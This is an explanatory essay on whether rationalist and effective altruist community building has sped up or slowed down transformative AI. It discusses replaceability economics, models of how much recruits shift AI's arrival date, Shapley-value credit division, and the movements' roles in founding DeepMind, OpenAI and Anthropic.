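# Does rationalist and effective altruist community building speed up or slow down transformative AI?

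## What community building is and what it would mean to speed up AI

Community building is work that brings people into a movement or field and connects, trains or funds them. Funders also call it field-building or capacity-building. The overlapping rationalist and effective altruist movements have done a great deal of it to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Some of the people, ideas and money they gathered also helped start the companies that now build the most advanced systems. People inside and outside the movements therefore disagree over whether the work has, on balance, brought nearer *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

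### The two movements

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement to an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer argued that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you also ought to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income.

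Much of the movement still has nothing to do with AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A for children in poor countries, and credits GiveWell's recommended charities with saving about 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for years received much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

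Rationalism began online among people who wanted to reason better by thinking in probabilities, noticing their own biases and following arguments even to strange conclusions. In *EA Safety* (2026), Rao, a critical observer who has blogged alongside the community for nearly twenty years, dates its start to the blog Overcoming Bias, around 2006 or 2007. The movement's central writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, so AI risk was a concern almost from the beginning. His Harry Potter fan fiction also drew in readers who were not looking for a movement. In an account he gave for Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, says he read it at 14 and through it found both the rationalist forum LessWrong and effective altruism.

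Effective altruists came to AI later than rationalists, through *longtermism*. This view, associated with MacAskill and others, holds that what happens to people in the far future matters a great deal morally, so preventing extinction deserves a very high priority. Someone who accepts it and takes Yudkowsky's warnings seriously will put AI near the top of their priorities. The two movements now share many members and a habit of weighing small chances of very large harms. Their forecasts differ, though, and Olvera stresses that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

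Effective altruism grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known donor and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic; he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Robinson says the movement has since started growing again. Meanwhile, AI safety has become partly independent of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. MacAskill (2025) writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that it is now a field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups often displace effective altruist ones on university campuses. Asya Bergal, who makes grants in this area, also has the impression that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter it directly. A good deal of community building therefore now recruits people into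 AI safety without asking them to join a movement.

*AI safety* is technical and policy work intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It is usually contrasted with *capabilities* work, which extends what AI systems can do. Some techniques belong to both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. This makes the model better at following instructions, which also makes it a better product.

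### What community builders do, and on what scale

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a charity that gives career advice, describes work with no standard job in it. One person writes a curriculum, another books the venue for a retreat, another manages researchers. The main forms are these:

| Form | What it offers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | Reading groups, retreats, a circle of friends with the same worry | Harvard's AI Safety Student Team |
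| Career advice | Guides, job listings, one-to-one calls | 80,000 Hours |
| Conferences and workshops | Contact between newcomers and professionals | EA Global, The Curve, FAR.AI's alignment workshops |
| Courses | Structured teaching, often online | BlueDot Impact |
| Fellowships | Weeks or months of training and mentorship | MATS (research), GovAI (policy), Tarbell (journalism) |
| Offices | Shared space for researchers and visitors | Constellation in Berkeley, LISA in London |
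| Forums and media | Debate, and many people's first contact with the subject | LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, AI in Context |
| Grants | Money for all of the above, and for individuals changing career | Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy |

These pieces work more in sequence than separately. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about such threats, went to a long workshop in California, took a bootcamp in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and later ran the Harvard group himself. Several people then persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Bergal chose this story and others like it as illustrations,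 and admits to some cherry-picking. The story shows how a programme meant to reduce risk can lead a talented person to a job at a company that builds frontier AI. It isn't enough to establish whether his being there makes AI safer, makes it arrive sooner, or both.

Advocates of community building usually justify it by what they call the multiplier effect. Someone could spend a little time on AI safety work, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for a whole career. Bergal argues that the second option nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact, provided that such friends are reasonably easy to persuade. But the multiplier also applies to capabilities work if recruits end up doing that instead.

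Bergal works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's capacity for making AI grants, and by her account it gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Constellation and BlueDot Impact. The team's remit covers global catastrophes in general, so not all of that money went to AI, though she says the team now focuses mostly on AI.

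The source of AI safety funding matters here because the budget rises and falls with the market value of the companies building AI. Chen (2026) names several sources in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*: employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also hold much of their wealth in assets tied to AI. More money is coming, since Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

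80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed published count, estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one), with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40% a year, though some of that must come from his using a longer list of organisations.

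The count is rough, and probably low. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He put Anthropic at 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind at 30, and readers thought both figures were too low. One reader noticed that McAleese's newer data had also raised his figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 1.5 to 2 times his count, or 900 to 1,200. (McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the revision.) Another reason to suspect an undercount is that, according to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot Impact has reached since 2021 now have full-time AI safety jobs. Unless almost everyone in the field has passed through this one course provider, the two sources define the field differently.

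MATS paid for a new survey of headcount and spending in AI safety in spring 2026. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), show why nobody has an exact number. One person held senior positions at four organisations, one scholarship programme spent perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI, and the total did not include the contractor, who had spent weeks focused entirely on the field.

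Training is now expanding faster than these headcounts suggest. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes, expect about 2,000 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and around 300 to complete other kinds. That is more people than McAleese's count of the entire 2025 workforce. Many will leave the field or hold more than one fellowship, but there are now enough fellows that where they end up matters.

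### Arriving sooner and arriving more dangerously

*Acceleration* is how much earlier transformative AI arrives because of some action. If a programme moves arrival from 1 June to 22 May of the same year, the acceleration is ten days. A delay is negative acceleration. Nobody knows the arrival date with or without the action, so any estimate of acceleration is a difference between two forecasts. A company that releases a product six months early does not necessarily bring transformative AI forward by six months, because later steps may depend on chips, electricity or ideas that the early release did not supply.

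It is difficult to estimate when transformative AI would have arrived without the action. The *counterfactual effect* of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. It depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Suppose a fellowship trains an engineer who then joins a capabilities team. The fellowship has sped up almost nothing if the team would otherwise have hired someone just as good a week later, but it has contributed most of a year's work if the post would have stayed empty for a year.

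Risk, the chance that transformative AI leads to severe harm, is separate from speed, and a programme can change both. It could speed AI up and also make it safer. To use invented numbers, its graduates might bring arrival forward by two days while their safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, after allowing for the two lost days of preparation. Showing that a programme sped AI up is therefore not enough to show that it did harm. A programme could also slow AI down and make it more dangerous. A delay can leave an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power or known techniques that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once someone used it, and a sudden jump may be harder to handle than steady progress. To reach a *net effect*, benefits minus harms, one has to decide how much a day is worth in units of risk.

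### Three questions that people run together

Arguments over whether "EA" or "the rationalists" sped up AI often slide between these:

1. What have the two movements, taken whole, done so far? This covers everything since the first blog posts, including books, recruits, policy work and the movements' part in the early AI companies.
2. What does a given type of programme do? A student reading group, an interpretability fellowship and a fellowship for journalists send different people into different jobs, and one may speed AI up while another slows it down.
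3. What would one more programme do now? This is the *marginal effect*, the effect of one more unit of an activity as opposed to the effect of all of it so far.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. If the movements helped to found an AI company in the 2010s, that may account for most of their total past effect, but running or cancelling a course next year would neither repeat nor undo the founding. The same applies to past benefits. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended a recent effective altruist conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. Even if he is right, a new student group can't repeat what the pioneers did. One recruit also made more difference among a few dozen people in 2017 than among a thousand or more now.

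Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety laboratory Redwood Research, told Bergal that community building had gone quite well and that he was excited about more of it. The first claim answers the historical question and the second answers the marginal one, and someone could consistently accept either and reject the other. Bergal warns against assuming that programmes today have the same effects as those from 2022 and earlier, and recommends judging particular interventions for particular groups of people. The marginal question also depends on how quickly newcomers become useful. One reader of her essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research, while another replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year.

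### The main positions

Some people think the field has so far done more harm than good. One complaint, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, is that the field sped up AI progress by drawing attention to the technology's economic potential. Others think the benefits outweigh any such harm. Bergal calls the record very positive on net, even counting Bankman-Fried's fraud against it. A third view is that the AI industry has so much money and so many engineers that a few thousand recruits could not have changed its timetable enough to matter. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes the outlook of effective accelerationists, who welcome acceleration because they think faster AI means earlier medical advances and higher living standards.

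Someone could also decline to choose. Philosophers use *cluelessness* to mean having no adequate basis for saying whether an action's total consequences are good or bad, and a person could study every programme in the table above and still be clueless in this sense.

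## How to separate a movement's effect from what would have happened anyway

An estimate of the two movements' counterfactual effect on AI's timetable has to account for how everyone else would have acted without them. If the founder of an AI company had gone into medicine, her investors would have put their money elsewhere, her engineers would have taken other jobs, and a rival might have started a similar company a year later.

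### Why "anyway" usually means "later"

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes a familiar defence of working in a harmful industry: if you don't take the job, someone else will, so your taking it changes nothing. Taken literally, this requires the other person to do equally good work on the same day. Something close to this happened with calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented it at roughly the same time, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not. Such an outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it.

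Even if someone else would have done the same work anyway, they would usually have done it later, because they would have needed time to have the idea, raise the money and hire the staff. That delay is how much the first person sped things up. "Anyway" can mean a delay of three months or one of five years, which is twenty times as long.

People who evaluate charities have run into the same difficulty. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, complained that several organisations often claim the same success. One evaluator replied that their group used to ask campaigners how much credit they deserved for a policy change. The campaigners gave answers like "40%", which the evaluator could not interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better, though that was also a hard question. Someone from 80,000 Hours wrote in the same discussion that the charity most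 often assumes a person would have made the same career change eventually, and counts its effect as bringing the change forward by 0.5 to 4 years.

A substitute can also do the same work at the same time but do it differently. If a less careful founder had started the same company on the same day, transformative AI might arrive on the same date but with greater risk.

### How many jobs a recruit adds

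Suppose 100 people who would otherwise have done something else take capabilities jobs. The number of people doing capabilities work rises by less than 100, because some of the 100 took jobs that other applicants would have filled. Textbook economics gives a formula for the size of the increase.

Two quantities matter, both elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to wages. Let e_d be the percentage by which employers expand hiring when wages fall by 1%, and e_s the percentage by which workers withdraw from the field for the same fall. Now add one worker to a field of Q people. The extra competition lowers the wage by a tiny fraction p. Employers create e_d × p × Q new posts, and e_s × p × Q other workers leave or never join. The market balances when the new posts equal the entrant minus the leavers:

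e_d × p × Q = 1 − e_s × p × Q

Solving for p × Q gives 1 / (e_d + e_s), so the net rise in employment is

**e_d / (e_d + e_s)**

If employers and workers respond equally strongly, each recruit adds half a job. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* reaches the same result with diagrams. It also answers the objection that no company notices one extra applicant. If 1,000 extra applicants would change hiring, each has on average a thousandth of their combined effect. Most will change nothing, but occasionally one will lead an employer to open a post.

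The share varies widely between fields. According to 80,000 Hours, it is close to zero where a regulator caps the number of places, as with British medical training. It is probably below a half in banking and consultancy, where workers can easily move elsewhere, and between a half and one in charities, where workers badly want to be. It may be close to one for very specialised posts that employers struggle to fill. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's essay, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8.

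Kuhn thinks people overrate replaceability because many firms hire everyone who clears a threshold rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so a new employee displaces nobody. (He also uses the fraction above, but for the share of the gains that goes to applicants, not for the number of jobs.) Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the threshold rises as a field gets crowded, because each hire is then worth less to employers. In the long run, he argued, something like the formula applies again. A firm can therefore sincerely say that it would hire any number of good people, and a recruit can still displace someone at another firm two years later.

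Leading AI companies compete hard for a small number of experienced researchers, which suggests a share near the top of Todd's range for those researchers and a lower one for ordinary software engineers. These are guesses, because economists have seldom measured the elasticities for single industries and the answer also depends on how one defines the market. In *Replaceability*, Christiano (2013) traces how taking a job affects other sectors. This matters for AI because a displaced engineer who joins another AI company is still doing capabilities work.

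Anyone who discounts a training programme's harm because its recruits are replaceable also has to discount its benefit, though not necessarily by the same amount. A recruit who takes a sought-after safety job may displace someone nearly as good.

### From extra workers to an earlier date

Adding researchers speeds up research, but doubling their number can less than double the speed, because some of them make the same discoveries. Economists usually write the speed of progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.

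Suppose AI is T years away at the current speed, and recruitment permanently raises research labour by a small fraction x. Speed rises by a factor of (1 + x)^λ, which for small x is about 1 + λx. The remaining distance is the same, so the journey now takes about T × (1 − λx) years. The date therefore moves forward by

**λ × x × T**

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a programme sends 100 people into a capabilities workforce of 10,000 and half of them are net additions, so x is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. With λ at 0.5 and four years (1,461 days) remaining, the shift is 0.5 × 0.005 × 1,461, or about 3.7 days, which is less than an hour per recruit.

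Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of how much the answer depends on each:

| Assumption changed | Shift in arrival date |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 days |
| λ is 0.75 | 5.5 days |
| Each recruit adds 0.2 of a job | 1.5 days |
| Each recruit adds 0.8 of a job | 5.8 days |
| The workforce is 5,000 | 7.3 days |
| Ten years remain | 9.1 days |
| λ is 1 and every recruit is a net addition | 14.6 days |

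How long a programme adds labour matters as much as how many people it adds. If the 100 would have joined two years later without the programme, it has supplied only two years of extra labour, and the shift is 1.8 days. The formula also assumes that the rest of the workforce stays the same size. If the rest doubles every year while the net additions stay at 50, the recruits become a shrinking share of the workforce, and the same reasoning gives a shift of about half a day.

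Estimates of λ are not very solid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses three quarters and warns that λ is difficult to estimate for the whole economy. When research slows down despite growing teams, the cause may be duplicated effort or harder remaining ideas, and the historical data do not easily separate the two.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks that a constant λ is wrong for very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that enough of them could make any advance arbitrarily fast. For example, however many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it and test it before they can start on the next. He is mostly concerned with the huge populations of AI researchers that automation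 might create. He believes that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up their work, so the simple formula is probably usable for a few hundred extra humans.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and an extra researcher without chips to run them on may spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers what would limit progress if AI sped up their work, and most named the time that experiments take to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore models research effort as depending on both labour and computing power. If each accounts for half of research input at the margin, a 1% rise in labour raises the combined input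 by about 0.5%, and the 3.7 days become 1.8.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* provides another check on the exponent for labour. It guesses that AI progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast, and puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight times. Those guesses imply exponents of 0.43 and 0.33, which already account for limited computing power. Adding people should help less than making existing people faster, because a larger group has to divide up the work. But the shortage of chips limits the benefit of a small increase in labour less than that of a fivefold one. An exponent somewhat below 0.5 seems reasonable to me, but it rests on two guesses.

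The formula also treats all recruits as equal. If one recruit in the hundred does the work of 200 average researchers, she matters more than the other 99 together, and an employer would also find her the hardest to replace. An average of 53 minutes per recruit could be right even if no single recruit's effect was close to 53 minutes.

The model fits founders worst of all. A founder adds jobs rather than an applicant, and by the same algebra applied to employers, each new job raises employment by e_s / (e_d + e_s), so a company that hires 500 engineers adds fewer than 500 to the field. But founders also bring in investors, buy computing power and provoke competitors, which a count of workers leaves out. Founding one company could have a larger effect than all the recruits the movements ever sent into capabilities jobs, or very little effect if a similar company would have appeared within months.

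Finally, AI increasingly does AI research. In the simple model, this feedback preserves a gain of a few days but doesn't turn it into months. If the companies reach a given level of AI three days early, and that AI then helps to build the next level, the next level also comes three days early. It will come less than three days early if it needs a chip factory that opens on its old schedule. AI labour also dilutes human labour, so 50 people become a smaller fraction of the total. But if the tasks that only humans can still do become a bottleneck, each person who does them becomes more valuable. Nobody yet knows how strong these effects are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the response of research effort to AI capabilities the hardest of its three terms to measure.

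### How to divide credit and blame

Many people contribute to founding a company, so each person's effect can still be unclear even when the company's effect is clear. Suppose an AI company brings transformative AI forward by 12 months, and a donor from the effective altruist movement and an outside investor both helped start it.

| | Each was necessary | Either was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the company | 12 months | 12 months |
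| Counterfactual effect of each party | 12 months | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 24 months | 0 |
| Shapley value of each party | 6 months | 6 months |

If two contributions led to a company that accelerated AI by 12 months, the counterfactual effect of each depends on whether the company needed both. If both were necessary, removing either one would have prevented the company, so each has a counterfactual effect of 12 months. If either was sufficient, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though together they produced the acceleration.

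Joey worries that several organisations will each take full credit for the same result. If five organisations are all necessary for it and each does this, the movement claims 500% of the result. In his example, a person hears of effective altruism through one charity, signs pledges with two more and gives $1,000 through a fourth. Each charity spent $500 on winning that person over and reports that it doubled its money, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey wants organisations to publish their methods, agree on common ones and submit to outside evaluation.

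One reply holds that nobody has made a mistake in such cases. The donor's effect is measured against a world without the donor and the charity's against a world without the charity, so the two effects need not add up to the effect of removing both. That is correct, and it means we should not add them. 80,000 Hours gave a more practical reply, saying that several groups are rarely each fully necessary and that the charity rarely claims more than 30% of the credit for a career change.

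Blame can be double-counted just as credit can. Suppose a company sped up AI by 12 months. One critic might attribute all 12 months to the company's donor, and another might attribute the same 12 months to the forum where its founders met. A reader who adds the two figures would wrongly conclude that the company sped up AI by two years.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides an effect among its contributors so that the shares add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. If two parties are both necessary for a 12-month effect, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 12 months. If either is sufficient, the first adds 12 months and the second adds nothing. Each party comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 6 months in both cases.

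Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that effective altruists should use the Shapley value instead of the simple counterfactual. It divides credit or blame into shares that sum to the total. Equal contributors get equal shares, the order in which they acted doesn't matter, and someone who never changes the outcome gets nothing. His most relevant example concerns GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Suppose ten people each replicate it and release it freely, and the first release causes all the damage, 10 million units. Each person has a counterfactual effect of zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but a Shapley value of one million units of damage.

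He also shows that people who each maximise their own counterfactual effect can do worse as a group. For example, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person who joins the shared project has a counterfactual effect of 100, so they all join, and the world gets 100 instead of 200. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases of cooperation.

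Using the Shapley value to make decisions is disputable. Suppose a project needs $1,000 from each of two donors and does 15 units of good, and the other donor has already paid. You can complete it, or spend your $1,000 on something that does 10 units. Your Shapley share of the project is half of 15, or 7.5, so if you compare shares you pick the 10 and leave the world worse off. Defenders answer that the other payment is now fixed and only your choice is still open. That repairs the example, but with only one agent left, the Shapley value is identical to the ordinary counterfactual. A reply to Joey makes a related objection. If 100 groups campaign for a law and any 50 would have been enough, funding one more achieves nothing, although an equal division credits each with a hundredth.

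The shares also depend on how one counts the parties. In Sempere's example, an Indian state vaccinates people and a small charity sends out reminders. If the government counts as one agent, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is split into ten necessary agencies, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. The same problem arises with the AI company above. If the movement's part is counted as three separate contributions, from a donor, a forum and a recruiter, and all three were necessary along with the investor, each of the four gets 3 months. The movement's total share then rises from 6 months to 9, even though the events are the same.

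To judge whether the movements sped AI up, then, the useful comparison is with when transformative AI would have arrived without any of them. The difference is 12 months if the company needed the movements and zero if the investor would have managed just as quickly alone. A funder deciding whether to support one more programme needs to know that programme's counterfactual effect. Shapley values are better suited to judging responsibility and track records, and they prevent ten people from each avoiding responsibility by pointing to the other nine. But calculating them still requires estimating what would have happened under every combination of contributors.

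### Charging the companies and crediting the benefits

Readers argued about this question in 2026 in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One wrote that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely construed, results of community building around extinction risk. The commenter wasn't sure they should be counted, but thought that if they were, community building had probably done strong net harm.

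Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that anyone who counts the companies among the movements' effects must also count equally remote benefits. He listed a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and the use of the movements' ideas by people now trying to make sense of AI. Those benefits might outweigh the acceleration. Another commenter agreed, said that a world without the movements would be facing the same dangers "more blindly", and doubted that the acceleration had taken away much useful time.

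Consistency requires judging the movements' harms and benefits against the same imagined history without them. That history lacks their part in the AI companies, but also their warnings, their research and the people they trained. It is inconsistent for a critic to blame the movements for the harms while assuming the benefits would have happened anyway, or for a defender to dismiss the companies as too remote to count while taking credit for every safety researcher with an equally remote link, such as having once read a blog post.

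But the rule counts both sets of consequences without settling which is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the movements would have delayed transformative AI by 12 months and, leaving the delay aside, raised the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If each extra month of preparation lowers that chance by 0.1 points, the delay would have lowered it by 1.2 points, and the movements did good on balance. If each month lowers it by 0.3 points, the delay would have lowered it by 3.6 points, and they did harm. Habryka accepts the rule and finds it "pretty plausible" that the total is strongly negative, while the commenter who agreed with him about the rule leans the other way.

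The comparison is harder because the warnings about AI may have been as replaceable as the companies. If other people would have founded similar companies two years later, perhaps other people would also have started to worry about AI two years later. But investors had a commercial reason to fund powerful AI whoever proposed it, and hardly anyone had a commercial reason to warn against it, so the warnings may have been less replaceable, which would favour the movements. 80,000 Hours takes this view. It attributes part of the growth of AI safety to the interest that language models aroused, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. It cites a survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific project among the most important influences on their path. This is decent evidence that the projects mattered to those people,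 but weaker evidence about how many of them would have entered the field later anyway.

The harms and benefits also overlap. If companies that the movements helped to start made language models arrive sooner, and language models then drew people into AI safety, part of the benefit came from the acceleration. Anyone who lists harms and benefits separately could easily credit the movements with those people as if their arrival hadn't depended on the acceleration.

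The dispute over the movement's total effect is of little help to a funder choosing what to do next. The commenter who sided with Habryka also expects future programmes to cause much less acceleration than any in the past, because so much money and talent now goes into AI from people with no particular interest in catastrophe. Habryka thinks the total combines some community building that is predictably very good with some that is predictably very bad. He roughly judges a programme by whether it mostly moves people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By this test, two fellowships with the same syllabus could be judged differently if one places its graduates in AI companies and the other in newsrooms.

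## The founding and funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

If the two movements sped up AI a great deal, they probably did so through DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and some of its senior staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Yudkowsky, people who read him, or donors who shared his worries appear in the early history of all three companies, but the evidence of what they contributed ranges from press releases to a single tweet. Some steps in that history are documented by records from the time or by several separate accounts, others are claimed by people involved, and a few are only inferred from timing and motive.

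### DeepMind

The earliest link is between Yudkowsky and Legg, and people usually date it to 2000, when Legg was a software engineer. There are only claims about how much Yudkowsky changed Legg's mind, and Legg had other influences. He told TIME that he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He would probably have expected such AI without Yudkowsky, who may have done more to convince him that it would be dangerous. Their connection is documented by 2008, when Legg's doctoral thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

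The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the investor Peter Thiel paid for. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk there about studying the brain to build general AI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the talk was a pretext, and Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm that retells Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives Yudkowsky a larger part. In that version, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

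The two accounts are compatible, and the evidence for the introduction is reasonably good. But the introduction may not have mattered much, since Hassabis had come to the conference to find Thiel and might well have met him without it. The conference itself mattered more, because it gave Hassabis, then an unknown neuroscientist with an unusual ambition, a way to reach a billionaire who shared that ambition.

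Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. His share was worth about $2.2 million at the time, which is consistent with the $2.25 million that American accounts usually give. Jaan Tallinn, later a major funder of AI safety, is sometimes named as another founding investor, but he says he joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

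Thiel was an odd ally for people worried about AI. Hodson reports that at the 2009 summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence starts improving itself very fast, would take too long to arrive. The rationalists' conference therefore put DeepMind in touch with an investor who wanted AI sooner.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, while other press reports give figures between $400 million and $650 million. By then DeepMind no longer needed unusual backers. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and Facebook offered more than Google. Hassabis turned Facebook down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

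### OpenAI

Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014. He boasted about the investment to Google co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company instead. Musk also reacted badly to Page's view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In 2015, he and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. Both then backed OpenAI, and according to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis felt double-crossed.

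Court filings in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, include emails showing that the founders feared DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Early in 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. These emails are better evidence than the two men's later public statements because they were written in private.

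The argument for founding OpenAI assumed replaceability. Altman thought AI was coming anyway, so he expected another developer to change who built it without making it arrive much sooner.

The movements' influence on that decision is harder to establish. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher close to both movements, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, and Musk recommended it on Twitter a few weeks later. In a blog post of February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI. He thanked several people for reading drafts of the post, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and two prominent members of the movements, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute.

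The timing fits this story less well for Musk. Months before Bostrom's book appeared, he tried to buy DeepMind, reportedly to safeguard it for humanity, so the book cannot have started his worry about AI. He might have picked up the same ideas earlier from DeepMind's founders or from Thiel, his former business partner, but that is an inference.

Effective altruist money came too late to explain OpenAI's founding. In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy said it mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety. The grant made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million OpenAI eventually received in charitable donations, and it mattered more after Musk left in 2018. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the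 size of the grant.

The lawsuit also brought out a later email, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. In it, Altman told the board on 1 October 2022 that a step he was describing "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes new efforts harder to fund. If this worked, OpenAI slowed some competitors down as well as speeding up AI development. But the email is evidence only of what Altman hoped to achieve, and two months later the success of ChatGPT drew more money into rival efforts than any such tactic could have kept out.

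### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had the closest ties to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings now run Anthropic as chief executive and president. Daniela Amodei has since said that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", which strikes her as a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, says that she has met effective altruists at the company but that the movement is "not a theme of the organization". People from effective altruist circles still join Anthropic. Karnofsky did so in January 2025, and *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is an essay by another employee who left the funder for the company.

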